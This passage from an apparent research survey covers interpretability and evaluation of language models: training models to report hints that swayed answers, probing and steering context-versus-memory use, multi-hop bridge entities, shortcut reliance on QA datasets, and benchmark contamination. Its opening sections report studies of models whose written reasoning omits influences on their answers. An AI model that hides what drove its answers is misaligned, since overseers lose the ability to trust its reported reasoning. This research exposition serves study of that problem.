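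On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected from 12 to 87 per cent, while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent. Prompts alone helped much less. For Qwen3-235B, the best prompt described the test to the model but still left it 25 points behind the trained version on a scale that combines detections and false alarms.

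The gains were much smaller for other changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". For gpt-oss-120b, the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on average. To test whether the reasoning was responsible, Hase and Potts also used a simulator that was given only the original answer. This simulator improved too on two of the four datasets, so the model's answers had become more predictable there rather than its reasoning more informative.

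Hase and Potts also had little success training Qwen3-235B on cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Its combined score rose only from 53 to 57 per cent, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an answer. A model that learns to report one kind of influence may therefore not report another, as Zhou and colleagues also found with system prompts.

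### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an unmentioned hint does not always prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A short text cannot describe everything a network computes, so an account may leave out a hint and still be right about other things that mattered. They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with hints. By the usual standard, at least 80 per cent of the explanations were unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 per cent. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it even though it never mentioned the hint.

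Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from gemma-3-4b mentioned it was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that omissions often result from the model selecting what to mention. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its responses would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. A user normally sees only one response. Sampling more responses did little to raise the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option.

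The objection still limits what a single omission can prove. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly notes that an answer may depend on the written reasoning even when that reasoning omits information from the prompt that also affected the answer. Written reasoning is therefore more useful for suggesting tests than for ruling them out. If a model writes that it compared the release dates of two films, a tester can swap the dates and see whether the answer changes. The tester should also try reversing the order of the films in the question, even if the model doesn't mention it.

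## Tracing the information inside the model

Swapping the release dates of two films can show that a model's answer depends on those dates, but not how the network gets from the dates to the answer. To study that, researchers examine the network's activations at each layer and token. They use three methods, from weakest to strongest evidence:

- Reading: they train a probe to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer came from the context or from memory. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, the network may not use what the probe can read.
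- Steering: they add a vector to the activations and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the network responds to that vector. But the change may be larger than any that ordinary prompts produce, so the network may not rely on it when left alone.
- Exchange: they run two prompts that differ in one respect and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer moves towards that of the other prompt, a difference that arises naturally in the network helps to determine the answer.

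Exchanging activations between two runs may produce a combination unlike anything the network normally computes. Researchers therefore need controls that copy an unrelated part of the activations in the same way.

### Reading whether an answer came from context or memory

Brink and colleagues built a probe to detect whether a model's answer comes from the context or from memory. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name from the passage without seeing it. If it could, they removed every mention of the name, so that the model had to answer from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in and removed a different one, so that the model had to answer from the context. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

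The main probe takes a weighted average h of the activations from all layers at the first token of the answer, and computes

P(memory) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training sets the vector w, the number b and the weight of each layer. On new examples, F1 averaged over the two sources was 0.91 to 0.92, and reading the activations at the end of the name raised it to as much as 0.96. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.66, so the wording partly predicted the label.

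The examples also contain a stronger cue, which is that the correct name is in the passage whenever the label is "context" and missing whenever it is "memory". A probe could therefore do well by detecting that the model is repeating a name from its input. To test for this, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer into an unrelated passage as a decoy. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and the score of a small neural network trained as a probe fell to 0.54, close to chance. The linear probe therefore detects more than repetition, but repetition also causes some of its errors.

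In another test, the team paired known facts with irrelevant passages. The probe labelled 92 per cent of the answers as coming from memory, so it was not just detecting that a passage was present. When a model could have used either source, the probe labelled 87 per cent of the answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models tend to use the context over memory, but nobody knew the true source of these answers, and a probe that partly detects repeated names would give a similar result. The study did not alter any activations, so it shows that the source can be read from them but not that the network uses this information.

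A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to pick the correct option of a multiple-choice question from activations computed before the answer. They warn that a score no better than always choosing the most common option does not show that the information is absent. A different probe, prompt or token position might recover it.

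### Steering towards context or memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single direction that controls the choice of source. Their prompts gave a false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, and told the model either to ignore it or to use nothing else. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on this task, they searched layer 16 for the direction u, a vector of length 1, that best switched the answer. They then left out the instruction and set the activation's component along u by hand:

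h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu,

with c = 6 for the context and c = −6 for memory. The model gave the right answer under both settings for 83 per cent of the items, compared with 95 per cent when it had written instructions. The same direction also worked on the version without this fine-tuning, for 73 per cent of the items.

Setting one number at one layer can therefore largely control which source the model follows. But the team chose both the direction and the values of c for how well they switched answers, so this result does not prove that the number determines the source when nobody sets it. The models that did best with written instructions also had the clearest natural difference along this direction between the two instructions (correlation 0.91), which is somewhat better evidence.

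### Exchanging the authority of a claim

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether a network uses such a direction when it is not being steered. Their prompts make a false claim and then ask a question that the model can answer from memory, such as what colour grass is. Each claim is worded with either high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). Qwen2.5-7B followed the context 90 per cent of the time with the high-authority wording and 14 per cent with the low-authority wording.

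The team estimated the direction from prompts in which the context is true, such as one saying that the grass is definitely green and another saying there is a rumour that it is green. The right answer is green either way, so the direction cannot simply reflect which source determined the answer. At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation for low-authority prompts from the mean for high-authority prompts to get the authority vector d, then scaled d to length 1 to get s.

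Steering with this vector changed how often Qwen followed claims. Adding 4d at one layer raised the rate for low-authority claims from 14 to 76 per cent, and subtracting 3d lowered the rate for high-authority claims from 90 to 6 per cent. But d is the average difference between the two kinds of wording, so results from three or four times d are weak evidence of how much the difference matters at its natural size.

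The exchange keeps the natural size. For an activation h, the number z = s·h measures how far h extends along the authority direction. To give a low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority counterpart, the team replaced its activation h_L with

h_L′ = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s,

which leaves everything at right angles to s unchanged. They also made the reverse swap. In both cases they repeated the replacement at eight layers, and the network recomputed the later activations after each one.

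Let p(H) and p(L) be the rates at which the model follows high- and low-authority claims. Let p(L←H) be the rate for low-authority prompts that received high-authority values, and p(H←L) the rate after the reverse swap. The result is

gap closure = {[p(L←H) − p(L)] + [p(H) − p(H←L)]} / [p(H) − p(L)].

The formula adds the effects of both swaps, so a perfect exchange, in which each group of prompts behaves as the other did before, would score 2, or 200 per cent. Suppose a model follows 90 per cent of the high-authority claims and 10 per cent of the low-authority ones. A gap closure of 68 per cent means the two swaps move these rates by a total of 54 points, for example from 90 to 63 and from 10 to 37. In that example, each swap moves its rate by about a third of the 80-point gap.

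The team compared the authority direction with several controls. A random direction had almost no effect, but it is a weak control because activations vary little along most directions. Covariance-matched controls use the difference between two real activations, with the authority component removed. Matched-spectrum controls are random directions weighted towards those along which real activations vary most.

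| Model | Gap closure | Average per swap | Effect relative to best covariance-matched control | Effect relative to best matched-spectrum control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 34% | 18 times | 7 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 28% | 2.9 times | 1.2 times |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 15% | 2.2 times | Barely larger |

Shih and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the exchange reproduces 30 to 68 per cent of the shift caused by authority, which is twice the average effect of each swap, and that matched controls reproduce almost none of it. The claim about controls is true of Qwen, but in Llama the best matched-spectrum control had nearly as large an effect as the authority direction. The evidence that this direction matters is therefore strong for Qwen and weak for the other two models.

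Even in Qwen, most of the effect of authority lies outside this direction. When the team added three more directions per layer, taken from prompts where context and memory conflict, the average swap covered 84 per cent of the gap on new facts, up from 33 per cent. However, directions built from shuffled authority labels did at least as well in 66 of 99 trials, and in all 99 when the team added only one direction. The added directions influence whether Qwen follows the context, but they don't seem to represent authority in particular.

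### Readable information with little effect

A direction that matters for one kind of question may not matter for another. Shih and colleagues wrote a second set of questions for Qwen, about what objects are made of. Exchanging values along directions learned from these material questions closed 57 per cent of the gap on them. Directions learned from the colour questions closed 9 per cent, and the best control closed 4 per cent. On the colour questions, the colour directions closed 74 per cent of the gap and the material directions closed 21 per cent.

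The values along a direction transferred better than the direction itself. Keeping the material directions but inserting values from colour prompts closed 68 per cent of the gap. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts, so the inserted values may encode little more than whether authority is high or low.

In questions about states and countries, the team found the clearest case of information that was readable but had little effect. A direction learned from one set distinguished high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 at all 28 layers of Qwen. AUROC is the probability that the direction ranks a random high-authority prompt above a random low-authority one. Authority changed the rate at which Qwen followed the context by 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states. But exchanging values at a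 single layer along the direction learned from the other set changed this rate by at most 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states.

This doesn't prove that the network ignores the direction on these questions. In the colour experiment, the team swapped values at eight layers, and swapping them at one layer had a smaller effect there too. Directions learned on the same set of questions might also have had a larger effect.

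Another part of the experiment avoids this problem by comparing readability with the model's ordinary behaviour. When the team added redundant sentences to the prompts, such as statements that each entity is itself, the effect of authority fell to 0.120 for countries and 0.065 for states, but authority remained just as readable. A probe's score therefore could not have shown how much the stated authority affected the answers.

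### Looking for the bridge entity

Similar methods can help show how a model answers a two-hop question from memory. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. If a model recalls the two facts in turn, it should represent him somewhere in its activations, even though his name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, searched for such representations in LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which takes an activation x from an earlier layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into next-token probabilities. At the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", they measured

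recall = log P(first token of "Stevie Wonder"), where P = softmax(W·norm(x)).

Here norm is the network's final normalisation step, W is its output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Recall of Stevie Wonder was higher for this phrase than for a phrase about another song, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". Across all questions, the right phrase gave higher recall about 70 per cent of the time; chance would give 50 per cent.

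The team tested the second hop by altering activations to increase recall of the bridge entity. This brought the model's predictions closer to those for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in about 60 per cent of cases. Both hops passed their tests about 40 per cent of the time, which is above the 25 per cent expected from chance but close to the rate expected if the two results were independent (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). Results varied widely by question type, and for up to 23 per cent of types both hops passed more than 80 per cent of the time. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

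Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes, a more flexible way of reading activations. They took an activation from a question such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and inserted it into a separate prompt listing names with short descriptions. If the model continued with John Lennon, the bridge entity, they concluded that the activation represented him. In six LLaMA and Pythia models, they found the bridge entity at the end of the first-hop phrase in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly in early layers. The answer usually became readable later, at the last token of the question. In LLaMA 2 13B, for example, the bridge entity became readable at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17.

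A readable bridge entity did not guarantee a correct answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, it was readable in 46 per cent of the questions that the model got right, and in the same share of those that it got wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately. On average, it first appeared at layer 9 in the correct cases and at layer 12 in the failures. Biran and colleagues suggest that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second. However, in two of the six models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

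To test their explanation, the team copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the network continue, which gave it another chance to use its early layers. At least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so these figures show what is possible with the best pair, not what a user could expect.

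### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. They reported that the model represented Texas in an internal step, which they could both see and manipulate. If the model uses that step, replacing Texas with California should make Sacramento more likely.

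The researchers found the step by drawing an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influence which others. *Circuit Tracing* explains that this method replaces some of the network's components with more interpretable ones trained to imitate them, then traces the resulting model rather than the original. The graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test by changing activations and checking the effect. A single example also cannot show how often the model answers two-hop questions this way.

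*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is part of Anthropic's newer work on reading Claude's internal concepts. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the Jacobian lens, a tool from July 2026, identifies concepts by how much an activation affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts. It is therefore less likely than an ordinary probe to pick out information the network never uses. But an activation that matters on average may still not affect a particular answer.

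### Whether hops happen in order

If a network works through a chain one hop at a time, each bridge entity should become readable before the entities that depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues challenged this idea in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026). They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B on questions with two, three or four hops. They used only questions for which the models answered the full question and every hop correctly.

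On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama, the bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the last token of the name that starts the chain. The answer became readable at layer 10.1, at the last token of the question. On four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before even the first bridge entity, which became readable at layer 5.6.

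Liu and colleagues propose that the network recalls many related facts at once in its early layers, with the more likely ones standing out, and that attention in later layers selects the facts needed. By the end of the question, the preceding words may be enough to suggest the answer before the network has worked out every link. They compare this early signal to intuition.

An answer that can be read from a model's early layers might not affect the output, so the team tested how much it mattered. They ran each question a second time with noise added to the name at the start of the chain, then copied individual activations from the noisy run into the normal one. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing them at the starting name. In Llama, disturbing them at the last few tokens had much less effect than at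 the starting name. Llama therefore seems to have depended on the early answer less than GPT-J did, even though the answer was clearly readable in Llama.

The study weakens the case for a fixed sequence of layers, at least for longer chains. It does not overturn the two-hop results, and it tested only two small models.

### Excluding direct associations

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly without working through either hop. If "Scarlett Johansson" often appeared near "United States" in its training data, the model may name that country when asked who hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born, without retrieving the year. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes knowledge-editing research that traced some failures to neurons linking the first entity directly to the last.

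*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) excludes such links by keeping only questions whose first and last entities never appear together in any of the 4.8 billion documents searched. It also discards answers that a model could still give after the first entity or the first hop was removed from the question. Among questions for which a model knows both facts, the paper measures the share that the model answers correctly without writing out the bridge entity. This share was about a third of that on a comparison set with a similar mix of questions but no protection against shortcuts.

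The best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored only 8.4 and 7.6 per cent overall. But 96 per cent of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity, so the overall scores almost entirely reflect performance on those questions. The table shows how much scores depend on the type of bridge entity.

| Model | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% |
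| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The country figures come from at most 166 questions, but the difference is far too large to be due to sampling error. These models could evidently combine some facts internally without a direct association. Consistent with the scores, Patchscopes also detected the bridge entity in Mistral 7B more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8 per cent of the questions for which it knew both facts, probably because writing down "1984" turns the second hop into an ordinary one-hop question. Pan and colleagues also note that a network has a fixed number of layers for silent reasoning but can continue the computation over many tokens when it writes out its steps. A low score for silent reasoning therefore doesn't reliably show how well a model answers multi-hop questions when it can write first.

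### Access, scale and transfer

Activations, like gradients, are available only to someone who has the model itself. The models that researchers examined here for bridge entities and for the choice between context and memory had 13 billion parameters or fewer, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a few LLaMA models with 70 billion parameters.

Small models may lack the mechanism that a researcher is looking for. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on a very simple two-hop question. The context contains three sentences that give people's birth years and three that say someone was born in the same year as one of those people. To answer the question, the model must combine the two kinds of fact to find a birth year. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Researchers who searched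 for two-hop reasoning inside these models would therefore learn little about a model that can answer the question.

The prompts are simple too. Shih and colleagues scored answers from a fixed list of 12 colours or 12 materials, and most of the two-hop questions have a single name or year as the answer. Few questions about a long report or a legal contract have answers like these. Brink and colleagues say that their probe has difficulty when an answer contains no clear name, and that each new model needs its own probe.

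Learning a direction for each task adds work, because it requires matched prompts whose correct answers the researcher already knows. Reusing a direction from another task takes less work but makes a negative result hard to interpret. If exchanging values along the reused direction leaves the answer unchanged, the model may not be using the information, or it may represent the information along a different direction in the new task.

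## Testing beyond the training distribution

In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction that strongly affected answers about colours had little effect on answers about materials. A model's behaviour can similarly change when the questions change. For instance, a model that resolves pronouns in Wikipedia biographies may pick the nearest place name in court records. Testers look for such changes by asking questions that differ from the training data in a known way.

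### What can shift

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) groups the differences between question-answering datasets into those in the passages, in the questions, and in the relation between the two. The table divides these categories further and adds one for new combinations of known facts.

| What shifts | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the text | Wikipedia in training, product reviews in the test |
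| Topic | Biographies in training, medical abstracts in the test |
| Wording | "Where was Strauss born?" becomes "Which country was Strauss a native of?" |
| Question type | Lookup in training, comparison in the test |
| Relation between question and passage | Writers see the passage in training; in the test, people ask first and a search finds the passage |
| Combination of known facts | The model has learned who directed a film and where that director was born, but has never met a question that joins the two |

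People who write a question with the passage in front of them can reuse its words. A model that matches words between question and passage will therefore do better on these questions than on ones that people typed into a search engine.

Incidental features of a document can shift too. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) altered five kinds of such features in retrieved Wikipedia text while keeping the content that answers the question. The robustness of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B varied notably with the kind of feature altered.

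### What a fall in accuracy can mean

Suppose the place name nearest to "born" correctly answers 95 per cent of the questions in an original test set and 60 per cent of those in a new one, which also contains unfamiliar vocabulary. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two imaginary models.

| | Original set: cue right | Cue wrong | All | New set: cue right | Cue wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
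| Model A | 98 | 58 | 96 | 98 | 58 | 82 |
| Model B | 96 | 96 | 96 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

Both models' accuracy falls from 96 to 82 per cent on the new questions. Model A's accuracy depends heavily on whether the cue is right, and it falls because the cue is wrong more often. Model B does equally well with and without the cue, and its accuracy falls because the vocabulary is harder. The totals alone do not show this difference. If the cue had been right for 95 per cent of the new questions as well, model A would have scored 96 per cent again and looked robust.

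New questions may also be harder for everyone. People score about 10 F1 points lower on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, than on SQuAD, so part of a model's drop in score from SQuAD to NewsQA can be explained without shortcuts.

### Early comparisons across datasets

In Fisch and colleagues' shared task, ten teams entered span-extraction systems trained on six datasets, and the organisers graded them on twelve others, six of which the teams knew nothing about until the end. The best system, from Baidu, averaged 84.1 F1 on new questions from the training datasets and 72.5 on the other twelve. The organisers' own BERT-large model scored 76.3 and 61.8. The systems that did best on the training datasets generally also did best on the other twelve.

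The organisers then fine-tuned BERT-large separately on a small sample from each of six unfamiliar datasets. Its average score rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with the Baidu system on only one of the six. A lack of examples from the new datasets therefore explained only part of the difference between the two systems.

Those datasets differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a loss. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, varied only the source of the text. They followed the procedure that had produced SQuAD to build datasets from four collections of text, giving the question writers almost the same instructions and pay. They then tested more than 100 models trained for SQuAD. Members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500. The table shows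 the average loss in F1 compared with SQuAD.

| New test set | Loss, models | Loss, people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set served as a control. Let L(S) be a model's error on the original test set S, L(D) its error on the whole source D from which S came, and S′ and D′ the new test set and its source. Then

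L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket measures overfitting to a test set that developers have reused for years, the second measures the effect of the new source, and the third is sampling error. When the new source is Wikipedia, the second bracket should be close to zero. The total was also small, so the models had not overfitted to SQuAD's test set, and the larger losses on Reddit and Amazon must come from the change of source.

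People's scores dropped almost as much on the new Wikipedia questions as on the Amazon ones, so the reviews themselves caused little of the drop. Miller and colleagues tested whether the models' drops could be explained by the types of answer, the difference in grammar between question and passage, or the reasoning required. For each factor, they reweighted a model's scores on the categories of SQuAD questions to match the mix of categories in the new set. The reweighted scores predicted only a small part of the drop, and the categories of reasoning predicted almost none. The cause could be shortcuts that work less well in reviews, unfamiliar language, or both.

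Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, extended the comparison to more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, and 16 datasets. Since better models usually do better everywhere, they measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution score lies above what its SQuAD score predicts:

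effective robustness = F1(new datasets) − β(F1(SQuAD)),

where β is the trend among models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD. If fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD typically average 55 elsewhere, a model that scores 80 and 60 has an effective robustness of 5.

Among fine-tuned models, architecture, size and two training methods designed to improve robustness made little difference. Models that answered without any fine-tuning, from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, were well above the trend, and the effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples increased from 16 to 1,024. Fine-tuning on SQuAD could have this effect by teaching models the dataset's shortcuts, or by teaching them harmless conventions, such as the usual length of a SQuAD answer, that raise SQuAD scores but barely help on other datasets.

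SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google searches, was the one dataset that did not fit the pattern. A better SQuAD score brought a smaller gain there than on the other datasets, and most models without fine-tuning had no advantage.

### Comparing accuracy on new datasets with reliance on shortcuts

Researchers often treat a high score on such datasets as evidence that a model does not depend on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this assumption on ten span-extraction models, all fine-tuned on SQuAD alone. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the team trained the other five. It ranked the models by exact match on each of several datasets, then ranked them again by how much they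 relied on five known shortcuts:

- Question-word distance: the answer is close to words from the question, as with the place name nearest to "born".
- Entity match: the answer contains the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "who".
- Keyword match: the answer shares rare words with the question.
- Shared words: the answer contains words from the question. The program that looks for this shortcut counts the words that the question shares with the whole passage.
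- Answer length: the answer has a particular length, usually a few words.

The method for measuring reliance comes from Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*. It has four steps:

1. For each item in SQuAD's validation set, a program calculates a number that represents the shortcut, such as how many words separate the correct answer from the nearest question word.
2. A threshold divides the items into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't. The tester tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the largest difference in accuracy.
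3. The tester measures the model's accuracy on 100 random samples of 800 items from each group. To allow for chance, only the gap between the two ranges of results counts, after leaving out the most extreme 2.5 per cent at each end.
4. The result is the relative drop, (A₁ − A₀)/A₁, where A₁ is accuracy when the shortcut works and A₀ is accuracy when it doesn't.

A model with 90 per cent accuracy in the first group and 81 per cent in the second has a relative drop of 10 per cent (9/90). If the ranges were 88 to 92 and 79 to 83, only the 5 points between 83 and 88 would count in step 3. The published figures are therefore minimum estimates.

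To compare two rankings, Štefánik and colleagues used Kendall's tau. If C pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2],

where n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The second column of the table compares the ranking by accuracy on each dataset with the average ranking by shortcuts. The third comes from a separate experiment, in which the team trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its average relative drop on SQuAD.

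| Dataset | Kendall's tau | Relative drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 or 0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 or 0.78 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

Two datasets have two values each because a figure and a table in the paper disagree. The individual models' scores, also listed in the paper, give the lower value in both cases.

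Scores on Natural Questions and SearchQA were much weaker indicators of reliance on shortcuts than scores on ordinary SQuAD questions. For example, T5-large scored highest on Natural Questions, but its average relative drop was 4.65 per cent, compared with 3.61 per cent for ELECTRA-large.

The evidence that TriviaQA is better than SQuAD at detecting shortcuts is weaker. With ten models, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by about 0.04, so only a few pairs separate the top four datasets. Answer length is also a doubtful measure of reliance on shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues ran the same comparison on SQuAD's human annotators and found that people also do worse on questions with longer answers, by about as much as most models. Without answer length, the published scores give a tau of 0.75 for SQuAD and 0.63 for TriviaQA, while Natural Questions and SearchQA remain below 0.2.

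The third column helps explain how a model can rely on shortcuts and still do well on a new dataset. Models trained on the other datasets rely on some of the same shortcuts as a model trained on SQuAD, so these shortcuts must also have helped in those datasets. An earlier study, *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), found that SQuAD and Natural Questions share another cue, the position of the answer in the passage. It measured how easy each of three shortcuts is to learn by the number of bits needed to communicate the answers when only that shortcut works. Answer position was usually the easiest in both datasets.

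A dataset that reveals shortcuts well is not necessarily good for training. RoBERTa-large's relative drop was almost five times as large after training on TriviaQA as after training on SQuAD. One team in the MRQA competition had likewise found that models fine-tuned on TriviaQA or SearchQA did relatively badly on the evaluation datasets. But part of the relative drop may instead occur because SQuAD is out of distribution for a model trained on TriviaQA, and such a model may lose more on any difficult item.

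Štefánik and colleagues could not fully explain why the datasets differ so much as tests. They suspect the format, because SearchQA marks the boundaries between snippets and Natural Questions includes reference marks, and a model may fail just because it hasn't seen such marks before. Their results cover only span-extraction models trained on SQuAD and only shortcuts already identified, so a model that relied on an unknown shortcut would look robust.

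### Removing shortcuts in training

If reliance on shortcuts caused the losses on new datasets, training a model not to use them should reduce those losses. Mikula and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on BERT-base. They applied each method to six shortcuts, one at a time, and measured the change in F1 on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

- Resampling repeats examples from the rarer group until those that the shortcut solves and those that it doesn't are equally common. The average change was −0.45 points.
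- LearnedMixin combines the model during training with a second model that exploits the shortcut, so that the first has to learn what the second cannot predict. The average change was −5.31 points.
- Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less confident on examples that the shortcut solves. The average change was +2.33 points.

Resampling was the only method that consistently reduced reliance on the chosen shortcut, but it did not improve the average score on new datasets. Confidence regularisation sometimes had the opposite result. When applied to the question-word distance shortcut, it raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points but widened the accuracy gap between questions that the shortcut solves and other questions by 1.1 points. A better score on new datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a shortcut.

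Correcting for one shortcut also tended to increase reliance on others. Where each method worked best, the gap for the other shortcuts grew by 0.31 to 0.6 points on average. The methods' settings also mattered. The team had tuned LearnedMixin and confidence regularisation on question-word distance, and both did best on that shortcut.

More recent methods address larger models. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) removes neurons linked to shortcuts from a single layer, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on questions for which a familiar visual correlation gives the wrong answer. With more of these questions in the training data, both models did better on kinds of misleading correlation they had not seen,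 but worse on ordinary questions. Some of their accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore have depended on the correlations.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and alter its input. If s is a value of the shortcut, a second model writes a version x(s) of the text x for each s. The method then averages the original model's predictions P:

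f(x) = Σₛ wₛ P(x(s)), where the weights wₛ add up to 1.

A model that infers people's occupations from their biographies may use gender as a shortcut. Matton and colleagues address this by averaging the model's predictions over versions of the text that differ only in the shortcut. If the model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.9 when the biography uses "she" and 0.5 when it uses "he", the equally weighted average is 0.7 for both versions, so the prediction no longer depends on the pronoun. In tests of six large language models on two text-classification benchmarks, the method often came close to fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut was balanced. But it has not been shown to work for question answering, and it requires someone to identify the shortcut and an editor that changes nothing else.

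### Contamination

The experiments on SQuAD depend on knowing what the models were trained on. Outsiders seldom know this about large language models, so they can't tell which questions are out of distribution. The training data may even contain the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways this happens: copies of a benchmark's files, blog posts and worked solutions that repeat its questions, similar questions in fine-tuning data, and deliberate inclusion to raise scores.

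In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported direct evidence of leaked test questions in four open base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet tuned to follow instructions. The study gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test. The study counted a test question as leaked only if the output matched the complete question, any options or passage, and the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The table shows the share of leaked questions in five question-answering benchmarks.

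| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Highest of the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 0% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| DROP | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| TriviaQA | under 0.1% | 0.3% |

Contamination therefore varies greatly between models and between benchmarks. A low rate does not prove that a benchmark is clean, because a model may have seen a question without reproducing it word for word in this test.

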